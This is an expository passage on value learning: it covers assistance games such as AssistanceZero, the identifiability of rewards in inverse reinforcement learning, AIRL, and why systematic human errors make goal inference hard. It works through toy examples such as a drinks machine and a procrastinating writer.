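### Larger assistance games

Until recently, researchers had solved only assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A player in the block-building game Minecraft has a blueprint of a house, and an assistant that can't see the blueprint tries to help build it. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns a point, and each incorrect one loses a point.

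A standard reinforcement learning method, PPO, learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the player will do next. A search procedure adapted from the chess and Go program AlphaZero then uses those predictions to plan.

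The assistant also needed simulated people to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions and tried several ways of modelling them. Models that only maximised reward built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. Behavioural cloning predicted individual actions well but built too slowly, apparently because its small errors accumulated. The best assistants practised with a combination of the two, in which a planner starts from the cloned policy. The most successful assistance game so far therefore relies on behavioural cloning to model the person.

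Laidlaw and colleagues compared this assistant with one trained to imitate an expert human helper, first using simulated players and then real ones:

| Assistant | Building actions by the simulated player | Share of the house the assistant built | Helpfulness rating from real players, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Imitates an expert helper | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
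| Expert human | – | – | 4.0 |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when playing alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When a player removed one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the rest.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to imitation, because the imitating assistant learned from only nine sessions with the expert, in addition to its training on simulated players. The test houses were new to AssistanceZero, but they came from the same collection as the training houses, so its prior was about right by construction. The experiment shows that a machine can plan well under great uncertainty about a goal, but it doesn't test what happens when the designers left the true goal out of the prior.

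Laidlaw and colleagues hope to train language models in the same way, with chat messages as the actions and a hidden task description as θ. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses a conversational assistance game to decide when such an assistant should ask a clarifying question. The method fixes a model of the user in advance, so its decisions are optimal only relative to that model.

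*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) presents the first efficient algorithms with a proven guarantee for a person and an assistant who play repeatedly and both learn as they go. Over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of what the best pair of policies would have earned. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable.

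## Whether behaviour determines the goal of a rational agent

A robot in an assistance game can keep learning about a person only while the person's behaviour provides new information. This limit is clearest in the easiest case, where the observer has unlimited data and the right behavioural model. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the question to 1964, when the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether an observer who watched a controller act optimally could recover the costs it was minimising.

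A noisily rational agent eventually takes every action. If it can also get from any state to any other, then as the record of its behaviour grows, the frequencies of its actions in each state converge to its policy π, and the frequencies of the resulting transitions converge to the transition probabilities P. If the observer also knows the discount γ and the inverse temperature β, only the reward R remains unknown.

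### Rewards that no record can tell apart

Two rewards, R₁ and R₂, produce the same noisily rational policy exactly when there is a function Φ, giving one number to each state, such that for every state and action

R₁(s, a) − R₂(s, a) = Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)]

E is the average over the next states s′ that the action might lead to. Φ is called a potential, and adding such a term to a reward is called potential shaping. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved the result above for the economists' model in 2002, and Cao and colleagues gave the corresponding result for the entropy version.

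At each step, the extra term adds the potential of the current state, Φ(s), and subtracts the discounted potential of the next state. In the discounted sum of rewards, each amount subtracted cancels the amount added at the following step. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and the agent's actions do not affect it.

To prove that shaping leaves the policy unchanged, let Q₂ and V₂ be the action values and state values under R₂, and try Q₂ + Φ as the action values under R₁. Adding the same number to every action's value in a state adds that number to the value of the state, because V = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ). The state values are then V₂ + Φ, and the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation for R₁ becomes

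R₁(s, a) + γE[V₂(s′) + Φ(s′)] = R₂(s, a) + Φ(s) + γE[V₂(s′)] = Q₂(s, a) + Φ(s)

So Q₂ + Φ solves the equation, which has only one solution. The policy depends only on differences in value between actions in the same state, and Φ cancels in those differences, so R₁ and R₂ produce the same policy.

Conversely, if the policies match, so do the log-odds between actions, so Q₁ − Q₂ is the same for every action in a state. The state values differ by this same amount, Φ(s), and subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives the formula.

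Cao and colleagues explain the gap by counting. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The missing numbers, one per state, are the state values. An observer can pick any state values and find exactly one reward consistent with both those values and the observed policy. More data can't help, since the observer already has the whole policy.

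### Tea and the left button

A drinks machine has two buttons. The left one brings tea and the right one brings an empty cup. One customer values having tea at 1 and everything else at 0. Another doesn't care about tea but enjoys pressing the left button, which is worth 1 to them in itself. Here β = 1 and γ = 1. Setting γ to 1 is safe because the episode ends once the cup arrives.

For both customers, pressing left is worth 1 in total and pressing right is worth 0, so both press left with probability e / (e + 1), or 73 per cent. The potential that turns one reward into the other is 1 for having tea and 0 everywhere else, and it moves the reward from the button to the cup.

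After an engineer swaps the wires, the customer who wants tea presses left only 27 per cent of the time, while the one who likes the left button still presses it 73 per cent of the time. Even years of records from before the swap would not have helped anyone predict which would happen.

Other customers besides these two would behave the same way. If tea is worth t and pressing left is worth l, behaviour under the original wiring shows only that t + l = 1. Someone with t = 3 and l = −2, who likes tea but dislikes pressing left, also presses left 73 per cent of the time.

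An observer who doesn't know the discount factor γ can infer even less about the goal. If the cup takes a minute to arrive, a customer who values tea at 2 but halves the value of anything a minute away behaves like one who values it at 1 and doesn't discount the delay. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) recounts that Magnac and Thesmar showed an observer can't separate the discount factor from the payoffs using choices alone, without some restriction on preferences.

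The same behaviour can also reflect different goals, depending on what the agent believes. A customer might press left only because they wrongly think the right button gives electric shocks. Economists usually exclude this possibility by assuming that people's beliefs match the real transition rules, which Rawat and Rust call a strong assumption. Where the reward is obvious, analysts can instead infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that set the server's reward at 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, then inferred how servers thought the direction of a serve affected their chances.

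### A reward that restates the behaviour

An observer is free to set every state value to zero. With β = 1, the matching reward is then R = log π, the logarithm of the cloned policy, which Rawat and Rust call the "trivial estimator". It always fits because the action probabilities in each state sum to 1, which makes the value of every state log 1 = 0. Each action's value is therefore just its immediate reward, since future states add nothing.

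At the drinks machine, this gives −0.31 for pressing left, −1.31 for pressing right and 0 for tea. Adding 1.31 to the reward for each button gives the rewards of the customer who likes pressing left.

The reward functions that fit an agent's behaviour always include one that simply rewards the observed actions and implies no further aim. A perfect fit therefore can't show that a learner has found a goal rather than copied the behaviour. Nor can it show that the agent has no goal, since a goal such as wanting tea can fit equally well. The view that people mostly follow learned routines and the view that they pursue goals can each explain every recorded choice.

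### Narrowing the answers

The usual remedy in economics is to assume that the analyst already knows the reward for one "anchor" action in each state. Magnac and Thesmar proved that this is enough. In Kang's version of the proof, the log-odds first give the difference in value between the anchor and every other action. If the anchor a₀ has a reward of zero and β = 1, the state values then satisfy

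V(s) = γE[V(s′)] − log π(a₀ | s)

where E averages over the states that the anchor leads to. This equation has only one solution. Combining V with the differences gives every Q, and subtracting γE[V(s′)] for each action leaves R.

Kang describes fixing the reward for one action in each state as a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong value produces wrong rewards, and possibly wrong predictions, while the model still fits the behaviour perfectly. Kang is right that the model can match any behaviour with these rewards fixed, but Rawat and Rust's warning matters more to anyone who wants to know the goal. At the drinks machine, only one action is available once the cup has arrived, so fixing its reward means fixing what tea is worth. From the same behaviour, an analyst who sets that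 reward to zero for convenience will conclude that the customer likes pressing left, and one who sets it to 1 will conclude that the customer wants tea.

The observer can also assume that rewards depend only on states. The difference between two such rewards then depends only on the state too, so E[Φ(s′)] must be the same for every action available in that state. Cao and colleagues prove that if only a constant Φ meets this condition, the observer can recover the reward up to an added constant, which doesn't affect behaviour. At the machine, Φ must be equal for tea and the empty cup, so the observer can conclude that tea is worth 1 more than an empty cup. The observer can also rule out "likes pressing left", because it isn't a reward for a state.

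Behaviour can sometimes refute the assumption that reward depends only on states. Suppose a third button brings tea, just as the left one does. A customer who cares only about states would press the two equally often, so if they clearly prefer the left button, no reward based only on states fits their behaviour.

Even if an agent's reward does depend only on the state, its behaviour may not determine that reward. A knight on a chessboard always moves to a square of the other colour, so adding 1 to the reward of every black square and subtracting 1/γ from every white one changes none of its choices. An observer therefore cannot tell from its moves whether it prefers black squares. A king can step onto either colour, so its moves would reveal the preference. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if an agent could reach either in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such pairs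 connects them. If actions are deterministic, the observer can recover a state-only reward exactly when all the states are linked.

The observer can also watch the same person under two sets of transition rules. At the machine, the observer can infer t + l from the customer's choices under the original wiring and l − t from those under the swapped wiring. If the customer presses left 73 per cent of the time before the swap and 27 per cent after it, then t + l = 1 and l − t = −1, so t = 1 and l = 0, which means the customer wants tea.

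Cao and colleagues prove a general version. Any two rewards that fit both records must differ by a shaping term under the first rules and also by one under the second:

Φ₁(s) − γ₁E₁[Φ₁(s′)] = Φ₂(s) − γ₂E₂[Φ₂(s′)]

If this can hold for every state and action only when Φ₁ or Φ₂ is constant, the two rewards differ by at most a constant. Changing either the discount or where actions lead can be enough to meet this condition. Swapping the wires lets us tell whether the customer wants the tea or the button, but it doesn't quite meet the condition, because we can't tell from their choices under either wiring how much they like standing at the machine compared with holding a cup of any kind.

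This method assumes that the reward stays the same when the environment changes. If no single reward fits both records, something in the model is wrong. The two environments also have to differ enough, because when they are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the reward.

A deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. Just before a known end, an agent has no future to plan for, so its choices reflect immediate rewards and the value of the ending itself. If customers know that the machine will shut down before it delivers anything, only those who like the left button have a reason to favour it. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can recover a reward this way, up to a constant, if the reward doesn't change over time, the final reward is known and the agent's actions can lead to sufficiently varied futures. The observer needs to see many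 runs up to the deadline, rather than a single long record.

### When AIRL finds the reward

AIRL, the adversarial method of Fu, Luo and Levine, tries to solve the problem during training by splitting its score, f = g + γh(s′) − h(s), into a reward g and a shaping term h. When training succeeds, f equals log π, so anything AIRL learns about the goal has to come from the split. Kang shows that the split is correct, up to a constant, under four conditions:

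| Condition | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The true reward and g depend only on the state | Reward can move freely between g and h, so every shaped reward fits |
| Each action has a certain outcome | f varies with the state that happens to come next and log π doesn't, so f may be unable to match it |
| Every state can follow from some state, and all the states are linked | g and h can shift by a different constant in each unlinked group |
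| Training reaches its exact optimum | f reflects an unfinished contest between the learner and the discriminator |

With all four in place, log π = R(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). Setting this equal to f and writing Δ for h − V gives

g(s) − R(s) = Δ(s) − γΔ(s′)

The left-hand side doesn't depend on the action, so Δ must be the same at every state the agent could reach next. Because all the states are linked, Δ is the same everywhere. If its value is c, then g = R + (1 − γ)c, the true reward plus a constant.

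Cao and colleagues found that the original statement of this result was unclear about the role of actions and, on some readings, too weak. For example, if an agent has only one action in each state, random transitions may still link all the states, but watching the agent reveals nothing about its reward. A later variant of AIRL replaces the value of the actual next state with an estimated average. According to Kang's analysis, this helps f match log π when outcomes are uncertain but doesn't make the split unique.

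These conditions exclude most economic problems, where payoffs usually depend on what people do as well as where they end up. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues that combined AIRL with an anchor. Readers of serialised fiction decided after each episode whether to continue, and the researchers set the reward for quitting, and the value of everything after it, to zero. This fixed h and allowed g to depend on the action. The researchers concluded that free access to weaker episodes keeps keen readers going and can increase later purchases. Fixing the value of quitting is more plausible than fixing the value of a cup of tea, but the conclusion still depends on that assumption.

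### Perfect agents reveal less

A perfectly optimal agent tells an observer less about its reward than a noisy one does. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares three behavioural models, each assumed to be correct:

| Behavioural model | Rewards that fit the same behaviour | What they agree on in the same environment |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | All those that make the same actions best | Which policies are best |
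| Noisy choice using ordinary Q, as in Bayesian IRL | Those that differ by shaping | The ranking of all policies |
| Maximum entropy, using soft Q | Those that differ by shaping | The ranking of all policies |

The two noisy models have the same ambiguity because the proof above works for both. Adding Φ to every action's value raises both the ordinary maximum and the soft maximum by Φ.

Noise helps because how often an agent makes a mistake indicates how much reward the mistake loses. At the fork in the park, rewards for grass of −7 and −700 both make the path best, so a robot that can take the path doesn't need to know which is right. But if the path is closed and the robot has to choose between crossing the lawn and going home, the difference matters. If several actions are equally good and an optimal agent only ever takes one of them, the observer can't recover even the full set of best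 policies. The advantage of noisy agents depends on their noise having the form the model assumes, which real people's errors may not have.

The same paper also allows rewards to depend on the next state, which splits the ambiguity into two kinds of reward change. The first kind is shaping that uses the potential of the state the agent actually reaches, which leaves the best behaviour unchanged under any transition rules as long as the discount stays the same. The second kind alters the reward for particular outcomes while preserving each action's average reward. Moving a reward from the arrival of tea to the left button is a change of the second kind, which is why swapping the wires exposes it.

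Changes of the second kind can be enormous without affecting behaviour. Suppose an agent can toss a fair coin. A reward of a million for heads and minus a million for tails averages zero, so no record of behaviour can distinguish an agent with this reward from one that is indifferent to the coin. If the coin wears down and lands heads 51 per cent of the time, the average rises to 20,000. The paper proves that after any change in the transition rules, however small, the rewards that fit the old behaviour include some that disagree about as much as two rewards can. Nearly every change in the discount has the same effect. This is a worst case that relies on extreme rewards, so a small change is less of a concern if the observer has good reason to think such rewards improbable.

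### Predictions that survive the ambiguity

An observer who can't determine the reward may still be able to predict what the agent will do. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, developed a general way to find out which predictions the data determine. They applied it to firms entering and leaving a market and to farmers' use of land, and in each case found that the data determine some predictions but not others.

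The drinks machine has both kinds:

| Change to the machine | Left presses if the customer wants tea | Left presses if the customer likes the left button |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% |
| Pressing right earns a bonus worth 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Weaker tea, worth half as much | 62% | 73% |
| Swapped wires | 27% | 73% |

The effect of the bonus is safe to predict because the bonus adds the same amount to both candidate rewards, so they still differ by the same shaping term. The effect of removing an option is also safe to predict, because the formula still holds for the remaining actions. The effect of weakening the tea is not safe to predict, because it depends on how much of the reward came from the tea.

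*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan and Bibaut, 2025) shows how to measure the uncertainty in value differences estimated from log π when flexible machine learning methods estimate the choice probabilities, π. It also covers an agent that replans after losing some of its options.

Weak assumptions can narrow the range of possible predictions. If an analyst assumes only that the customer dislikes neither tea nor the left button, t lies between 0 and 1, and the share of left presses after the swap lies between 27 and 73 per cent. If the analyst also assumes that tea matters to the customer at least as much as the button, the upper limit falls to 50 per cent. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* describes economists using such inequalities to bound the effects of a change when they can't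 determine the payoffs.

Sometimes a machine has to act in a new environment before better evidence arrives. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) sort the existing approaches into three groups. Some methods plan with any reward that fits the observed behaviour, and do well if it is the right one. Others minimise the largest possible loss, which can be overcautious and hard to compute. A third group averages over the candidate rewards, which requires choosing weights. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1 makes some policies more probable than others before anyone has seen the agent act. Their own weights treat all policies alike. That is a reasonable default for reproducing behaviour, but it is not the same as being neutral about what people want.

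The analyst can start from the change whose effect they want to predict. If it only removes options or adds a known bonus, the record of past choices is enough. If it alters where actions lead or how far ahead the agent looks, the analyst needs a reward known from some other source, a defensible restriction on what the agent could care about, or a record of the agent in circumstances where the candidate goals would lead to different choices. For example, an analyst who wants to predict whether the walker will still go to the café after it moves across the park would learn more from a week when the walker knows the café is closed than from years of ordinary mornings.

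## Whether goals can be inferred from people who err systematically

An observer who watches the walker during a week when the café is closed can infer the walker's goal only by knowing how the walker turns wants into actions. Someone who forgot about the closure would set off for the café as usual, and so would someone who enjoys the stroll. Noisy rationality allows for random slips, but people also repeat the same mistakes. They put off dull work, misjudge risks and let irrelevant numbers affect what they will pay. Sceptics argue that if an observer has to work out both the goal and the mistakes, behaviour alone can't reveal either.

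### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of a reward R and a planner p. A planner is a rule that turns a reward into a policy, so it contains all of the person's skills, biases and blind spots:

p(R) = π

A planner may be perfectly optimal, or it may include a tendency to procrastinate. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the environment and the person's complete policy π, so the observer can already predict every action and would learn nothing more by watching. The observer must still split π into a planner p and a reward function R.

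The first theorem in "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) is that for every policy π and every reward, some planner turns that reward into π. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always returns π. Behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward unless the observer assumes something about the planner.

Observing a person in more environments removes much of the ambiguity if they are rational, but doesn't help if they may err systematically. A customer at the drinks machine who changes buttons after an engineer swaps the wires may want tea, or may hate tea and have a planner that reliably picks whatever they hate.

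A robot that knows nothing about the planner can't guarantee low regret either. Regret is the difference between what the robot's policy earns under the true reward and what the best policy would earn. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that if every reward function with values between −1 and 1 remains possible, then for any policy the robot chooses, some reward function gives it at least half the largest regret that any policy could have.

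To see why, take any reward R and let V be the total that a policy earns under it. Under −R every total changes sign, so the best policy is the one that was worst under R. For the robot's own policy, then,

regret under R + regret under −R = (max V − V) + (V − min V) = max V − min V

The right-hand side is the largest regret possible under R, so at least one of the two regrets must be at least half that size. If the walker might value tea and coffee at anything from −1 to 1 each, a robot that always fetches coffee could have a regret of 2. Choosing between the drinks by coin toss limits the expected regret to 1, and no other rule can guarantee a lower one.

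### Why the simplest explanation can be wrong

When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann define simplicity as Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. They then construct three pairs of planner and reward that fit any behaviour. For the walker who turns left at the fork, these are:

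| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about the walker |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns the observed policy whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing, and turns left anyway |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the walker does, 0 for anything else | Wants to turn left for its own sake |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the walker does, 0 for anything else | Hates turning left, and always does what they hate most |

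Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate because they only restate the policy. They are also about as simple as an explanation can be. Applying the planner to the reward in any pair that fits the behaviour produces the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each degenerate pair is just the policy plus a short piece of code, so none is much more complex than the policy. If the simplest pair that fits takes a million bits to describe and the extra code takes at most 200, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,200.

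A similar trick works on sensible explanations. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Then −p applied to −R produces the same policy as p applied to R. Suppose the sensible explanation is that the walker wants coffee and is fairly good at getting it. The explanation that the walker hates coffee and is fairly bad at avoiding it differs only by two minus signs, so we can't choose between them by preferring the simpler one.

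The theorem that any reward fits, the regret bound and the fact that the three pairs reproduce the behaviour don't depend on the measure of simplicity. The results about simplicity hold only for what Armstrong and Mindermann call a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one that can express the extra code briefly. Someone could design a language in which the true planner and reward have the one-character name "0" and everything else is extremely long, and researchers have no agreed definition that excludes such languages. This leaves a gap in the proof, but exploiting it isn't a promising way to infer people's goals. Ordinary languages can express the extra code in a few lines, because it consists of operations such as finding the largest of several numbers, and a designer would have to know the true planner and reward already to give them a short name.

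Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with arguments but no proof, that any sensible pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. A sensible planner has to include information that the policy doesn't contain. It has to specify the size of every bias in every situation, including details such as why irrelevant numbers seem to sway people's bids for chocolate more than their bids for wine. It also has to reflect human judgements about what counts as a mistake, which vary between cultures and even within one person. In a 1974 study, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational choice in a gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

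The sceptics' case doesn't depend on that conjecture. If it is true, preferring simpler accounts leads the observer towards nonsensical ones. If it is false, the sensible account is still only as simple as its own negation, so the observer needs something other than simplicity to choose between them.

Using a different measure of simplicity does not solve the problem either. Penalising slow programs leaves the indifferent pair about as simple as before, and the other two as well if the planner can read the reward's source code. Penalising only complex rewards favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, while penalising only complex planners favours the greedy ones. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest could still meet that requirement.

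### Why better predictions are not enough

The AI researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion without theorems. In his "easy goal inference problem", an observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers even this problem wide open.

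Inferring goals is difficult when we want a machine to do better than the person it observes, because it must then distinguish the person's mistakes from their preferences. More accurate predictions don't help, because a perfectly accurate model reproduces the mistakes too. Christiano therefore calls the error model, which describes those mistakes, "the main affair". He accepts that simple error models work in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. He also suspects that progress in cognitive science may reveal that what a person really wants was never well defined.

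Steinhardt and Evans describe how a wrong model of a person leads an observer to infer the wrong goals. The observer can be mistaken about which actions the person could have taken, what they knew or what they were planning. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes they knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting a password and resetting it, an observer who doesn't allow for forgetting may infer that they like resetting it.

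One example is a writer who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and waits until the last day. Suppose the work has a disutility of 1, the finished paper has a utility of R, and each day of delay carries a tiny penalty. A rational writer would start on the first day if R is greater than 1 and never start if R is less than 1. An observer who assumes the writer is rational would therefore take the delay as strong evidence that the writer doesn't care about the paper.

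Many people discount hyperbolically, which means that a short delay matters a great deal when it starts now and much less when it starts later. Suppose the writer divides the value of anything t days away by 1 + t, and gets the reward the day after doing the work. If R is 2.5, then, leaving out the tiny penalty,

- working today is worth 2.5/2 − 1 = 0.25
- working tomorrow is worth 2.5/3 − 1/2 = 0.33
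- never working is worth 0

The writer decides to work tomorrow. The next morning the calculation is the same, so the writer puts it off again. On the ninth day the writer can no longer delay, and works because working is worth 0.25 and not working is worth 0. Any R between 2 and 3 produces this pattern, which means the writer could value the paper at anywhere from two to three times the effort it takes.

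Steinhardt and Evans ran Bayesian IRL on an example of this kind. After six days, a model that assumed noisy rationality was very confident that the writer didn't care about the paper. When the writer finished it on the ninth day, the model's estimate of R returned roughly to where it had started, because only a lot of noise could explain the whole sequence. A model that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting never became confident that the writer didn't care.

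In that example, the better model of the writer would also predict better, but Steinhardt and Evans argue that this isn't always so. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve a goal on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boredom is right on 99 per cent of days, and a model that includes the real goal but has a few details of the plan wrong could easily score worse. But if a shortcut to the goal then appeared, the first model would predict that they would ignore it.

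Sometimes even accurate predictions of people's behaviour cannot establish what they value. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a long-term smoker, Bob, who would carry on smoking even if a fully effective treatment were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The hypothesis that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour accurately in a wide range of circumstances, including many that never arise. Most people who know something about addiction would still hesitate to accept it, because of their understanding of addiction rather than any failed prediction.

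### How much a slightly wrong model matters

No behavioural model of a person will be exactly right, so much depends on whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far a person can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward goes wrong:

| Model the observer assumes | Departures that leave the best policies right | Departures that leave the ranking of all policies right |
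|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None |
| Noisy choice using ordinary Q | Any, if the person takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | A different β |
| Maximum entropy | No simple description | A different weight on entropy |

The noisy model tolerates the most error. Under the first condition in its row, a person's choices can be noisy in almost any way, as long as the best action remains the most frequent. Systematic errors are worse than random ones because they can violate this condition. The writer's most frequent action was to wait, and for someone who values the paper at 2.5, waiting was a mistake on each of the first eight days.

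A wrong β can be tolerated because it multiplies every inferred reward by the same factor, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. In the example of the fork in the park, the observer had already fixed the penalty for a step at 1, so the rewards could not all scale together, and assuming a different β changed the inferred dislike of grass instead.

None of the standard models could guarantee the correct optimal policies if the discount or the transition rules were wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that even a nearly correct discount or nearly correct transition rules don't guarantee similar rewards, contrary to what they had presumed in 2023. They measure the error as a distance between two rewards, from 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order to 1 if they rank them in opposite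 orders. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart.

On this scale, the error from the noisy and maximum-entropy models stays within ε exactly when the person's behaviour matches the model's prediction for some reward within ε of their own. A bias therefore causes little error only if the resulting behaviour resembles the rational pursuit of a slightly different goal. The writer's delay does not meet this condition, because it resembles the rational behaviour of someone with a very different goal.

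Even a tiny error in the assumed discount can lead to an error of up to 0.5 in any environment where actions make a difference. Suppose the walker can go straight to the café or stop at a kiosk on the way. Take any reward, add 900 for going to the kiosk and subtract 1,000 for the step from there to the café. For a walker with γ = 0.9, the change is worth 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so their behaviour stays the same. At γ = 0.89 it is worth 900 − 890 = 10, which could easily make the kiosk the better route. An observer who wrongly assumes 0.89 sees the same behaviour with or without the change, so they must draw the same conclusion in both cases. With larger numbers, the two rewards are further apart at 0.89, and a single answer can't be close to both.

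Errors in the transition rules have the same effect. Suppose that on a slippery floor, a step to the right lands directly to the right, diagonally up or diagonally down, each with probability one third. One agent gets a reward of 1 for any of these moves. Another gets −1 for moving directly right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If leftward moves earn the same rewards with the signs reversed, both agents head right. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, the first would still go right but the second would go left. An observer who doesn't realise that the floor is slippery can't infer the correct goal for both.

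Even a small error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred ranking. Someone who very slightly prefers tea may press the left button 50.1 per cent of the time, and someone who very slightly prefers an empty cup 49.9 per cent. They behave almost identically but have opposite rankings. Mistaking one for the other is not very serious, because neither person cares much which cup they get.

These are all worst-case results, so they show that an observer can't have a guarantee, not that typical errors are large. The kiosk example needs rewards of about a thousand that cancel almost perfectly. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards could remove the counterexamples. For example, if only a single transition carries any reward, a wrong discount can't change which policies are best. But the restricted set has to include the true reward, and the observer can't check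 from behaviour whether it does.

Experiments suggest what happens in less extreme cases. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lawrence Chan and colleagues tested IRL in 2021 with many models of bias from behavioural psychology. They found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the error can shrink as the model improves. The second finding is encouraging because the worst-case theorems allow large errors no matter how close the model is to correct. Joey Hong and colleagues analysed sensitivity to wrong models in 2022. Skalse and Abate object that many of that team's results rely on a technical condition, strong log-concavity, without establishing whether it usually holds. Like Arora and Doshi, they also object to measuring error by the numerical distance between rewards, as Hong's team did.

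### What the remedies have to assume

The most direct reply to the sceptics is to put known biases into the planner. Owain Evans and colleagues did this for an approximation of hyperbolic discounting, and other researchers have done it for attitudes to risk and for people who plan in stages. The observer must know which biases matter and what form they take, because IRL will treat any missing bias as a preference. Psychologists keep discovering new biases, and Christiano expects a full description of human imperfections to be no easier to write than one of human behaviour. That is a strong objection to inferring everything a person values, but a weaker one in a narrow task where two or three biases account for most mistakes.

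Rohin Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn the planner from data instead. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a flexible planner that starts out noisily rational and then adapts to fit a systematically irrational agent. They call the work a promising first try that assumes the person is close to noisily rational and that the learner can train its planner on labelled examples, where it already knows the reward. Such examples avoid the first theorem, since an observer who knows both R and π has direct evidence about p. The observer then has to assume that people plan in the same way when the reward is unknown, but someone who plays chess well may still choose a pension badly. The results were mixed, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification* reports that Shah and colleagues found significant practical challenges.

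Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid specifying a planner. They require only an upper limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses by acting imperfectly. They keep every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits, so each new demonstrator can only narrow the set.

In the park example, the path is two steps longer than the lawn, and the walker dislikes crossing the grass as much as walking c extra steps. Suppose the walker, who takes the path on 88 per cent of mornings, loses at most half a step a morning on average by sometimes taking the worse route. The average loss is 88 per cent of the difference between the routes if the path is worse, and 12 per cent if the lawn is worse, so c must be between about 1.4 and 6.2. A second walker with the same dislike of grass and the same limit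 on losses crosses the lawn on 88 per cent of mornings, so c can be at most about 2.6. Together, the two walkers' choices place c between about 1.4 and 2.6 without the observer having to choose a value of β.

Kim and colleagues tested their method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal and ignored the rest. They took the policy that was best under the true reward and measured how far it fell short of the optimum under the inferred reward, so a perfect inferred reward would score 0.

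| Demonstrators | Feasible rewards | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

Maximum-entropy IRL barely improved because it fitted one reward to the pooled behaviour, and most demonstrators ignored any given portal. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a small language model on demonstrations of arithmetic with five software tools. Each demonstrator could use one tool properly and made dummy calls to the others. The model scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for the maximum-entropy version.

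The limits serve as the planner here. They rule out the anti-greedy explanation, because under it people would lose far more than their limits allow. A reward that is the same everywhere still satisfies the limits, just as it passes Ng and Russell's test. Kim and colleagues therefore also look for a reward that separates the demonstrators as clearly as possible from a baseline policy they assume to be much worse. With only one demonstrator, a reward for whatever that person did could pass both tests. When nobody knows the right limits, Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them, which is workable for arithmetic but harder for a question like how badly people save for old age. The method also relies on demonstrators having different weaknesses. They did in the grid, where at least one demonstrator knew each portal, but almost everyone shares the tendency to procrastinate.

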